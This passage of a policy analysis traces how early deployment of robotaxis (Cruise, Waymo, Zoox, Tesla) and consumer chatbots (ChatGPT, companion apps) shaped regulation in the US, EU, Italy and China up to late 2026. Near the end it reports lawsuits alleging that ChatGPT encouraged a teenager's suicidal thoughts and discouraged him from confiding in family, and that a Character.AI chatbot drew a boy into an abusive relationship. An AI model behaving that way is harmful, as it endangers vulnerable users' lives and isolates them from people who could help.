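The DMV obtained the full recording ten days after that meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Under the 2020 decision, this automatically suspended Cruise's CPUC permission to carry passengers in the deployment programme. The step-back trigger worked, but three weeks late, because the DMV first had to learn what had happened.

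Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and lost its chief executive in November. The fines were small for a company of its size: $112,500 from the CPUC, $1.5 million from NHTSA and $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors over a false report. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, since it could not earn fares or log driverless miles while Waymo did both. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably one cause among several.

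### Why the permission outlived the company

The DMV did not suspend Waymo, and the CPUC did not reopen the decision that let companies like it charge for rides. In January 2024 Waymo applied to extend its paid service to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, according to CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*. The CPUC's staff approved this on 1 March, less than five months after the dragging. Paid driverless service was by then routine enough in law for staff to extend it to a new city without a vote by the commissioners. Staff may decide such a request when the only question is whether it falls within what the commission has already authorised (CPUC, 2024).

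Driverless taxis were still few. When Cruise's disappeared, San Franciscans still had Waymo, human-driven taxis and Uber, and there was no great disruption. Regulators could have stopped Waymo too with only modest disruption, so it is unlikely that they let the service continue because it was too late to end it.

Waymo's record is a better explanation. In its protest, the city had acknowledged that most of the documented incidents did not involve Waymo, though it could not tell whether Waymo's cars performed better or had driven less. Withholding information was also Cruise's own failing. Regulators could therefore reasonably see the affair as evidence about Cruise alone.

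California's DMV could suspend one company's permit in a day, whereas changing the rules for everyone took months of notices and comments. This made it convenient to treat an incident as one company's failure. California had an elaborate permit system and Arizona had almost none, but both punished the company responsible and let others continue. Removing the worst operator may even have helped the others keep their permission, because it removed the source of most incidents that opponents could cite.

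This approach works less well for faults that companies share. The city had also reported Waymo cars interfering with emergency crews, but suspending Cruise did not give the CPUC a performance standard or make Waymo report its unplanned stops. Pennsylvania's response to the Tempe crash shows that a state can treat one company's crash as a reason to examine every company.

The earlier history is also evidence against the idea that deployment forced regulators to allow driverless cars. In rules that took effect in 2018, California dropped its plan to require a licensed driver in every car. No company was then running driverless taxis for the public there, but Google had already lobbied, NHTSA had sent its 2016 letter, and more permissive states were competing with California. Early deployment had more influence on the terms under which the cars could operate. By August 2023 driverless cars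 already covered San Francisco at all hours, and the commission treated their presence as the default, so the city had to justify any limit.

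## Robotaxis and assisted driving, 2024 to December 2026

The driverless taxis that California approved in 2023 still had steering wheels. Waymo and Cruise had fitted their software to ordinary cars that already met the federal safety standards, so neither needed NHTSA's permission for the cars. A car built without a place for a driver is harder to fit into American law because many of the standards were written for cars with human drivers. Its maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption, wait for new standards, or certify the car as compliant itself, on the theory that rules about drivers do not apply to a driverless car.

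Amazon's Zoox self-certified its car in 2022 and eventually accepted an exemption, while Tesla self-certified its car in 2026 without seeking an exemption.

### Zoox certifies its own car

Zoox's robotaxi has four inward-facing seats, can travel in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022 the company announced that it had certified the car as meeting every applicable federal standard. American carmakers certify their own models, so Zoox did not need NHTSA's approval first. NHTSA (2025) later called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a car when it could have sought an exemption.

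NHTSA doubted that the car complied after seeing published images of it. In September 2022 the agency ordered Zoox to explain its reasoning, and in March 2023 it opened an audit, in which staff inspected two of the cars. Although the audit covered only 64 cars, the staff's report came in December 2024, more than two years after NHTSA's first questions. It listed several apparent violations.

The dispute was about how to read rules written for human drivers. If a standard requires a brake that the driver operates by foot, a car with no driver either violates the standard or isn't covered by it. NHTSA held that some hand and foot controls, along with wipers and mirrors, were required even in a self-driving car. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company's reading was reasonable. Zoox pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that such cars could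 do without a driver's seat and some manual controls, and suggested that the agency could clear up any ambiguity by reinterpreting the standards.

NHTSA maintained that Zoox needed an exemption, so Zoox requested one without conceding that it was required. Zoox was already running its cars in Foster City, San Francisco and Las Vegas. It told NHTSA that it would keep running them while the agency considered the request, and that it expected the audit to be resolved if the exemption was granted.

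### Permission to demonstrate, August 2025

Federal law lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations, but until 2025 the agency used this power only for imports. Between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 imported automated vehicles. In April 2025 it extended the programme to American-made vehicles, arguing that the old practice favoured companies that built their cars abroad. Zoox requested its exemption six weeks later, in June.

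NHTSA granted Zoox's request for an exemption and closed the audit on 4 August 2025. It announced the two decisions together and did not mention a fine. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called the exemption "a win-win for safety and innovation". The exemption covered all the audited cars except some 2023 models that Zoox had already taken off the roads.

NHTSA made its permission conditional on, among other things, Zoox removing or covering every statement that the cars met federal standards. NHTSA therefore never accepted Zoox's reading of the law, and another company cannot cite the case to show that a car without pedals complies. The case is more encouraging to other companies as a practical precedent, because Zoox certified a car that NHTSA thought unlawful, kept operating through a long audit and then received permission.

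Zoox's exemption letter (NHTSA, 2025) contains 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep fares. Its cars could drive only on listed roads, at up to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas, and not in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 mph. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any car stop or pull over. Zoox had to report crashes within one business day. It also had to report, within five days, any car that had been stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without help. San Francisco had complained in 2023 that California did not make companies report such stops.

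Zoox also had to send NHTSA a monthly report of the miles each car had driven and each time a remote assistant had given unplanned help. It could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had submitted a report on a full month of operation, met with NHTSA and considered the agency's comments. This was a stage gate, a test that a deployer must pass before its permissions widen. The published letter includes no minimum safety score, although NHTSA redacted some details.

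### Paid rides and terms that can widen

The demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026. On 30 July, NHTSA granted Zoox a different kind of exemption, which allows commercial service. The law requires NHTSA to seek public comment before granting this kind. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the new exemption covers up to 2,500 cars a year for two years.

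| | Demonstration, August 2025 | Commercial service, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | None | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Number of cars | Listed cars only, at most 50 at a time at first | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Length | One year | Two years |
| Procedure | Letter to the company | Public notice and comment |
| How terms change | NHTSA approves a change on request | NHTSA issues a new Operational Authorization |

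An *Operational Authorization* is a separate document that specifies where and how the exempted cars may run. NHTSA had seldom attached conditions to commercial exemptions, and those it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the cars. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms suit automated cars badly, because a service may begin with a few slow cars in one area and later do much more. The exemption now contains a permanent condition that the company must obey its current authorization. Zoox can request a new authorization to add a city or a capability, and NHTSA can grant it without reopening the exemption.

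NHTSA can also tighten the terms. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists conditions that include remote assistants, limits on driving in bad weather, monthly reports and advance disclosure of major software releases. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and a "kill switch" must allow it to order every car to stop if it identifies an imminent danger. These powers are broad, but nothing in the list requires NHTSA to use them after a particular number of crashes or blocked fire engines.

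The public has less of a role once the exemption is in place. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency discusses the conditions with the applicant beforehand and publishes each authorization when issuing it. Anyone who wants an exemption changed or ended has to petition NHTSA. California staff similarly extended Waymo's paid service to Los Angeles in 2024 without a vote by the commissioners.

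The two-year limit is also a weak constraint because it applies to building the cars. Zoox can keep a car on the road after July 2028, subject to the exemption's terms, and if it applies for renewal at least 60 days before the deadline, the old exemption continues until NHTSA decides. A future regulator could therefore find up to 5,000 cars already on the road. It would have the legal power to stop them, but doing so would be much harder than refusing the first 64 would have been.

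The day after the grant, NHTSA published an interim rule that allows commercial exemptions to cover cars built before the exemption began. The rule took effect before the agency had considered comments on it, though NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment at the request of a carmakers' trade group. The rule let Zoox convert its 105 existing demonstration cars to paid service. Of the decisions that July, this one comes closest to accepting a deployment because it already existed, though refusing would have had only minor consequences.

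Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August (AutoTechInsight, *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*). It still needed state permits to charge in California (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

### What NHTSA meant by "as safe"

NHTSA could grant the exemption only if it found Zoox's car at least as safe overall as a car that met all the standards. It made that finding and excused the car from parts of eight standards. According to NHTSA's summary of the decision, six of these cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes and window glass, and two cover the protection of passengers in a crash. The test for brakes is whether the car stops as quickly as one with a pedal. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said that Zoox's systems clearly exceeded the equivalent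 requirements for an ordinary car (Carrier Management, 2026).

This finding covers the vehicle but provides little information about how well its software drives. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, NHTSA noted that no federal performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver, and added that in an exemption decision it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". Under the law, NHTSA compares Zoox's car with one that meets the standards, and Zoox's car must match it. Waymo's cars meet the standards, and no standard measures Waymo's driving, so a driving test for Zoox would impose a requirement that its largest rival does not face.

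This is open to some dispute, because NHTSA must also find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest, and it may set any terms it considers appropriate. It used that power to restrict driving in bad weather and to require reports about driving. It could perhaps have asked for more evidence about driving on the same grounds, but it chose to check the equipment before launch and supervise the driving afterwards.

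Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Morrison answered that NHTSA acts quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour and had responded to earlier incidents with investigations and recalls. This only partly addressed the complaint, because Kurdock wanted proof before the cars entered service and Morrison described what happens after something goes wrong.

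Zoox, for example, had recalled its software that same month after an incident near a fire scene. San Francisco had reported similar problems with Cruise and Waymo three years earlier. Zoox (2026) told NHTSA that this was its only such event and nobody was hurt, and it updated the affected cars. The system for finding and fixing faults had worked, and NHTSA granted the exemption about three weeks after Zoox decided on the recall.

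In March 2026 NHTSA began work on the first federal standards for how automated cars drive. It is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards body to gather data for those standards. Federal standards must be objective and testable, which is difficult when the task is driving through a city. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, NHTSA plans to use the reports it requires from Zoox to help write a national standard. If so, early operators will supply much of the evidence for the rule that later governs them, and that rule may closely match what their cars can already do.

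In June 2026 the United States also voted for a global regulation on driverless cars, alongside China, Japan and European governments. The regulation relies partly on a *safety case*, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. Such an argument is hard to turn into the objective test that American law requires.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla began commercial service with a few of its two-seat Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards, although they have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 cars the same day. It will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on the company's own decision that certain standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab.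 NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla's approach with that of Zoox, which petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July.

Some observers had expected the Zoox decision to help Tesla, whose driving system uses only cameras. Critics have long doubted that this is safe enough. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, told Axios that NHTSA had now put on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. On this reading, Tesla can certify its car without settling doubts about the cameras, and has to defend only its claim that a car without a driver needs no mirrors or pedals.

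NHTSA rejected that claim when Zoox made it, and the July decision did not reverse the rejection. If a car without these controls already complied, Zoox would not have needed an exemption from the standards on brakes and rear visibility. Grant's point is therefore sound but limited. It answers the main criticism of Tesla, but Tesla could still be challenged on the claim that NHTSA rejected in Zoox's case.

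Tesla may benefit more from delay than from its legal argument. The Zoox audit took 21 months to produce findings, and at that pace the Cybercab audit would produce its own in mid-2028. NHTSA has proposed changing the standards on wipers, defrosting and brakes for cars without manual controls, and plans similar changes for mirrors and lamps. It says that once these changes are complete, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary. Tesla could then be operating lawfully without having won the legal argument. But NHTSA has already studied the question once and could move faster this time. If it finds violations before the standards change, it can order a recall.

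For now, Tesla has fewer obligations than Zoox because it certified its own car. It is not subject to an annual limit of 2,500 cars or an Operational Authorization, though it must still report crashes, and NHTSA can still act against a defect. Another company choosing between the two approaches might conclude that it would face years of supervision if it asked permission, but could keep its cars running during an audit if it certified them itself.

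Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Tesla's certification is sound. NHTSA sent the company 21 questions about the Cybercab, but the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA had also withheld the attachments to Zoox's 2025 request, because Zoox claimed they were confidential.

### Did Zoox's cars change NHTSA's mind?

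The three checks set out at the start can help show whether the early cars shaped the later decisions. NHTSA's earlier position is well documented. In December 2024 it believed that Zoox's cars broke the rules, and eight months later it allowed them. Zoox had only a few dozen cars and no fare-paying customers, so it could not have mobilised users as Uber had. The larger change was in the government, where the Trump administration took office in January 2025 and soon made removing regulatory barriers one of three principles of its automated-vehicle policy. Duffy presented the Zoox exemption as part of a contest with China.

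The change of government is also only a partial explanation. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed its own programme for automated vehicles, under which some commercial operations might be possible. Officials in both administrations therefore wanted a lawful way to run unusual cars and did not need a fleet of robotaxis to persuade them, though Zoox's self-certification may have made the question more urgent.

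The wording of the conditions shows more influence from Zoox. The 2025 letter barred passengers under eight, in line with Zoox's terms of service, and the commercial exemption also sets a minimum age of eight for unaccompanied children. NHTSA required Zoox to monitor its remote staff at least as often as Zoox had said it would. Details of one company's practice have become legal conditions, as the first film crews' proposals did in their drone exemptions. These conditions bind only Zoox so far, but if the next company's authorization contains the same age limit, Zoox's policy will have begun to turn into a general rule.

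NHTSA announced its broader plan for adjustable authorizations in June 2025, two months before it exempted the first Zoox car. It said the plan built on experience with demonstration exemptions, which until then had all gone to imported vehicles. The standards NHTSA now wants to change include seven of the eight in Zoox's exemption, but this too is weak evidence of copying. Any car without a driver has the same trouble with wipers and mirrors, and NHTSA had been studying the problem for years.

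The third check lacks a good comparison because companies chose to start in places that welcomed them. California and Texas, two of the earliest robotaxi markets, have recently adopted formal policies, while bills have failed in several states with less experience of the cars, but the early markets might have approved the cars anyway. In Zoox's case, the evidence so far suggests that a regulator that was already willing ratified the deployment with conditions, and that the fleet was too small to force the decision.

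### Crash reports without mileage

Under its 2021 crash-reporting order, NHTSA received reports between June and December 2025 of 517 crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. The reports have been useful for finding faults. By July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

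They are much less useful for deciding whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, complained in 2026 that most companies do not report how many miles their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. According to Funk and O'Neil, robotaxi companies also report many minor bumps that a human driver would never report, which makes the cars look worse in a simple count. NHTSA narrowed the reporting requirements in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date would not prove that the cars had improved.

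NHTSA required monthly mileage figures for every car in Zoox's demonstration exemption. It could extend that requirement to every operator, including those that need no exemption. Much of the data that California's commissioners lacked in 2023 was still missing three years later for every company except Waymo.

Waymo publishes its mileage. In a 2025 paper, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing suspected serious injuries. The exact figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the researchers were assessing their own employer's cars. The study is still far better evidence than regulators had in 2023, and it supports the decision to let Waymo keep operating.

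Waymo's record does not show that other companies' cars are safe. Zoox and Tesla use different software from Waymo's, and Tesla also uses different sensors. There is a little more than one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet the size of Zoox's could run for years before anyone could tell whether its cars kill more or fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's record may still make politicians and passengers more comfortable with robotaxis in general. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment without evidence of safety.

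Polls by GrowSF, a local political group that supports robotaxis, found that 44 per cent of San Francisco voters favoured them in September 2023 and 67 per cent in July 2025. The rise fits Bode and Huelss's idea that use changes what people consider normal. But the first poll came a month after Cruise's cars had blocked traffic and collided with a fire engine, and by the second Cruise had stopped operating there. Voters may have grown used to driverless cars or simply preferred Waymo's to Cruise's.

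### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

In assisted driving, the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla can sell it in the United States without prior approval. In the European Union, a carmaker first needs *type approval*, a certificate from one national authority that is normally valid in all 27 member states.

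European rules did not cover everything that Tesla's system does. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation covers such technology. The maker applies to one national authority and must show, with test results, that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, while the European Commission considers whether to authorise an EU-wide one. In the meantime, other EU countries may choose whether to recognise the provisional approval.

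The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026. Other countries then recognised the approval one by one, and press reports in late November put the total at 12 of the EU's 27 member states. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. National representatives may vote on 15 December.

This procedure lets a company build support before the decisive vote, much as Uber gained ground suburb by suburb around Portland. A government that has allowed the system on its own roads for months would find it awkward to vote that the system is unsafe. But recognition is voluntary, so the early countries may be those that already liked the system. The vote also takes population into account, so several small states cannot make up for the opposition of a few large ones.

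Article 39 limits how far early approval can commit the EU. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, but cars already built under it can still go on the road in the countries that recognised it. Europe has therefore set some of the terms of a reversal in advance, which American law has not done for the Cybercab.

The main safety question about a supervised system is whether drivers will keep supervising it, which the operator in Uber's Tempe crash had stopped doing. Drivers may supervise less as the system improves. The safety case for the Dutch approval relies partly on the driver's attention, and only months of use on ordinary roads by owners who are not trained test drivers will show how well they stay attentive.

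### Governments that held back

Testing cars on city streets has not always led to permission. In Washington, D.C., where companies were already testing, the city council has been considering a bill that would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage companies from letting empty cars circle, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. The bill has stalled. Bills failed in Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are trying to write local rules for cars already being tested on their streets.

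Robotaxis differ from ride-hailing partly because drivers, who had campaigned for Uber, now worry about their jobs, and their unions have helped to defeat robotaxi bills in many states. The president of a Teamsters local in Washington accused technology companies of trying to "steamroll cities into changing laws". Another reason is that test cars carry few or no paying passengers, so hardly anyone loses a service if the law stays the same. Uber now lobbies for laws that would require networks to combine robotaxis with human drivers, partly to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead.

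Some states may also impose requirements that NHTSA says it cannot. A bill in New Jersey would require automated cars to carry at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would in effect ban Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace differing state rules. Federal vehicle standards generally override state standards on the same subject, so a national driving standard could stop states from requiring more. States have more freedom to experiment until NHTSA writes one.

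China has shown that a government can halt expansion even after large fleets are in service. More than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped in Wuhan, and the authorities then froze new permits. The freeze also held back companies whose cars had not failed, whereas California had suspended only Cruise. A broad freeze is reasonable if regulators suspect that other fleets could fail in the same way. China later lifted the freeze, so the outage only delayed the industry's growth.

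## Consumer chatbots, 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, whereas a robotaxi company needed several before it could charge a passenger in California. No American law required an agency to approve a general-purpose chatbot before its release, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, mostly acts afterwards. European data protection law applied from the first day, but companies first judge their own compliance with it, much as American carmakers certify their own cars.

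ChatGPT took over deciding what to tell a person who asks for information or advice. It writes each answer, and nobody reviews the answer before the user reads it. OpenAI (2022) called the launch a "research preview" and admitted that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and responded to harmful instructions. It asked users to report such problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback.

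According to an account reproduced by Willison (2023), some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch. OpenAI began selling subscriptions on 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the launch.

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the time of OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of conversations up to mid-2025. It passed a billion users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). No other deployment described so far spread as fast.

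### The case for releasing early

OpenAI described the launch as a step in its *iterative deployment*, which meant releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from how people used each one. It explained its reasoning in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI here means AI that is generally smarter than humans). The company argued that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It said gradual release would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

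This is an answer to the prediction side of Collingridge's dilemma. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, a developer can release a weak version and watch what happens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it more bluntly that month: "showing these tools to the world early, while still somewhat broken, is critical" (quoted in Mims, 2023, *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*).

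Mims also interviewed people who disagreed. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared the release to putting a possible carcinogen in drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after first encountering a new idea, so a later correction may not undo what they learned from a chatbot. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, pointed out that new drugs and new forms of transport have to meet standards before release, but AI had no such standards.

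The philosopher Moti Mizrahi took the comparison with drugs further in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He wanted AI companies, like drug companies, to test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent, and to show that the products are safe and effective before selling them. His point about consent is strong, particularly for people who never use a chatbot but whom it may describe falsely. But such a trial would have been less useful than he implies. A few thousand volunteers using ChatGPT for some weeks would have exposed its factual errors, which OpenAI had already admitted, but probably not harms that are rare or that build up over months of conversation.

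OpenAI's argument has a different weakness, in that it supports releasing something early but not releasing it free worldwide. In 2019 OpenAI had published GPT-2, a much weaker language model, in stages. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement the company published in 2025, attributed that caution to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. The company now expected continuous progress, and in that case, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, responded that the company had shared lessons at each stage.

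*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage thought the statement put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. California's commissioners had put a similar burden on San Francisco in 2023. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would be that similar.

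OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms from early release could shift, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans, but it did not say what evidence would lead it to do so. It also had commercial reasons to continue. Users' prompts helped to improve the product, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Mims that firms without such data were at a huge disadvantage. The company was therefore the first to learn much of what society was supposed to learn from early release.

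### Italy switches ChatGPT off

The first serious test of whether a government could still reverse ChatGPT's launch came after four months. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, it objected that there was no legal basis for the "massive collection" of personal data used to train the system and that children could use ChatGPT because nothing checked their age, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog's temporary block on ChatGPT*. The European Audiovisual Observatory recorded that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

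Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people registered, and make users in Italy declare that they were adults. It had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and object to the use of their data, even if they had never used the service. It also had to run a publicity campaign and submit a plan for proper age checks by the end of September.

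ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI offered some of its privacy changes outside Italy too. All European users could now keep their conversations out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The Garante ratified the deployment on substantive conditions, but none required OpenAI to retrain its model without the data whose collection the regulator had questioned. The company changed the notices, forms and settings around the model and kept the model in service.

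The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to OpenAI's conduct. Under European data protection law, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

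The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. The judge found that the case had begun lawfully, but that the Garante should have handed all of it to Ireland once the subsidiary was recognised. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the ruling is a formal precedent only about jurisdiction.

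No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by then, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling. In its assessment, regulators had more success when they acted quickly. For example, the Irish authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. The Italian block worked in the same way, because OpenAI could get its users back by complying. The fine came two years after the launch, and by then OpenAI had rearranged its business and could challenge the regulator's authority.

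### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU was already writing a law on AI when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classed systems mainly by intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, so its maker would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. An ordinary chatbot only had to tell users they were dealing with a machine. This approach offered no obvious way to classify a model that could screen applicants, write poems or give medical advice, depending on what its user typed.

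People often credit ChatGPT with bringing such models into the law. The successive drafts support only part of that account.

| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No separate category |
| Position of member states, December 2022 | High-risk duties for general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses, with the details left to the Commission |
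| Position of the European Parliament, June 2023 | Separate duties for "foundation models", including reducing risks, documentation and registration; a summary of copyrighted training data for generative ones |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful |

The member states adopted their position six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had been negotiating for more than a year, so they had decided to cover general-purpose AI before there was a deployment to react to. After the release, legislators began to regulate the model itself, regardless of its use, and this became one of the main disputes in the final negotiations.

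Developers had lobbied against a broad high-risk classification. OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents TIME published in June 2023. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a prominent AI start-up to protect.

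The developers got part of what they wanted. The Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Companies may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. But the developers still have binding duties, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

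Early deployment probably made these rules stricter, the opposite of what happened with Uber. ChatGPT's users gave legislators a reason to act and did not campaign against the rules. Yet none of the four texts would have required a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. The Act also required new models to comply from August 2025 but gave those already on the market two more years.

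Company practice also influenced the content of the duties. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement that its Preparedness Framework, an internal procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, had helped inspire safety commitments that 16 AI companies signed at a global summit. The European code of practice, published that July, likewise calls for developers of the most powerful models to write and follow a safety framework. This looks like a practical precedent becoming part of a regulatory system, though regulators might have asked for a written safety plan without it.

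The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the original deadline.

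Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through the Parliament, defended it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* as a way to establish legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. A less visible drawback of the sixteen-month delay is that it lets more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption. The Act largely exempts those already in use when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

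This delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, and chatbots had to identify themselves as AI from the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For an ordinary chatbot, that is close to what the Commission proposed in 2021.

### Companion chatbots and minors

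Telling users that they are talking to a machine does little for those who already know it and have become attached anyway. Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and remember enough to sustain the relationship. In February 2023, before it acted on ChatGPT, Italy's Garante ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

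American authorities acted only after users had died. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the product was defective and had drawn him into an abusive relationship. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use.

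Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared to accept this argument at that stage. She let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treating the app as a product for some of them. The ruling was preliminary but important for later plaintiffs. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the company was liable for what its chatbot had told a child.

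In September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting any company of breaking the law. The inquiry could give regulators information that only the companies had.

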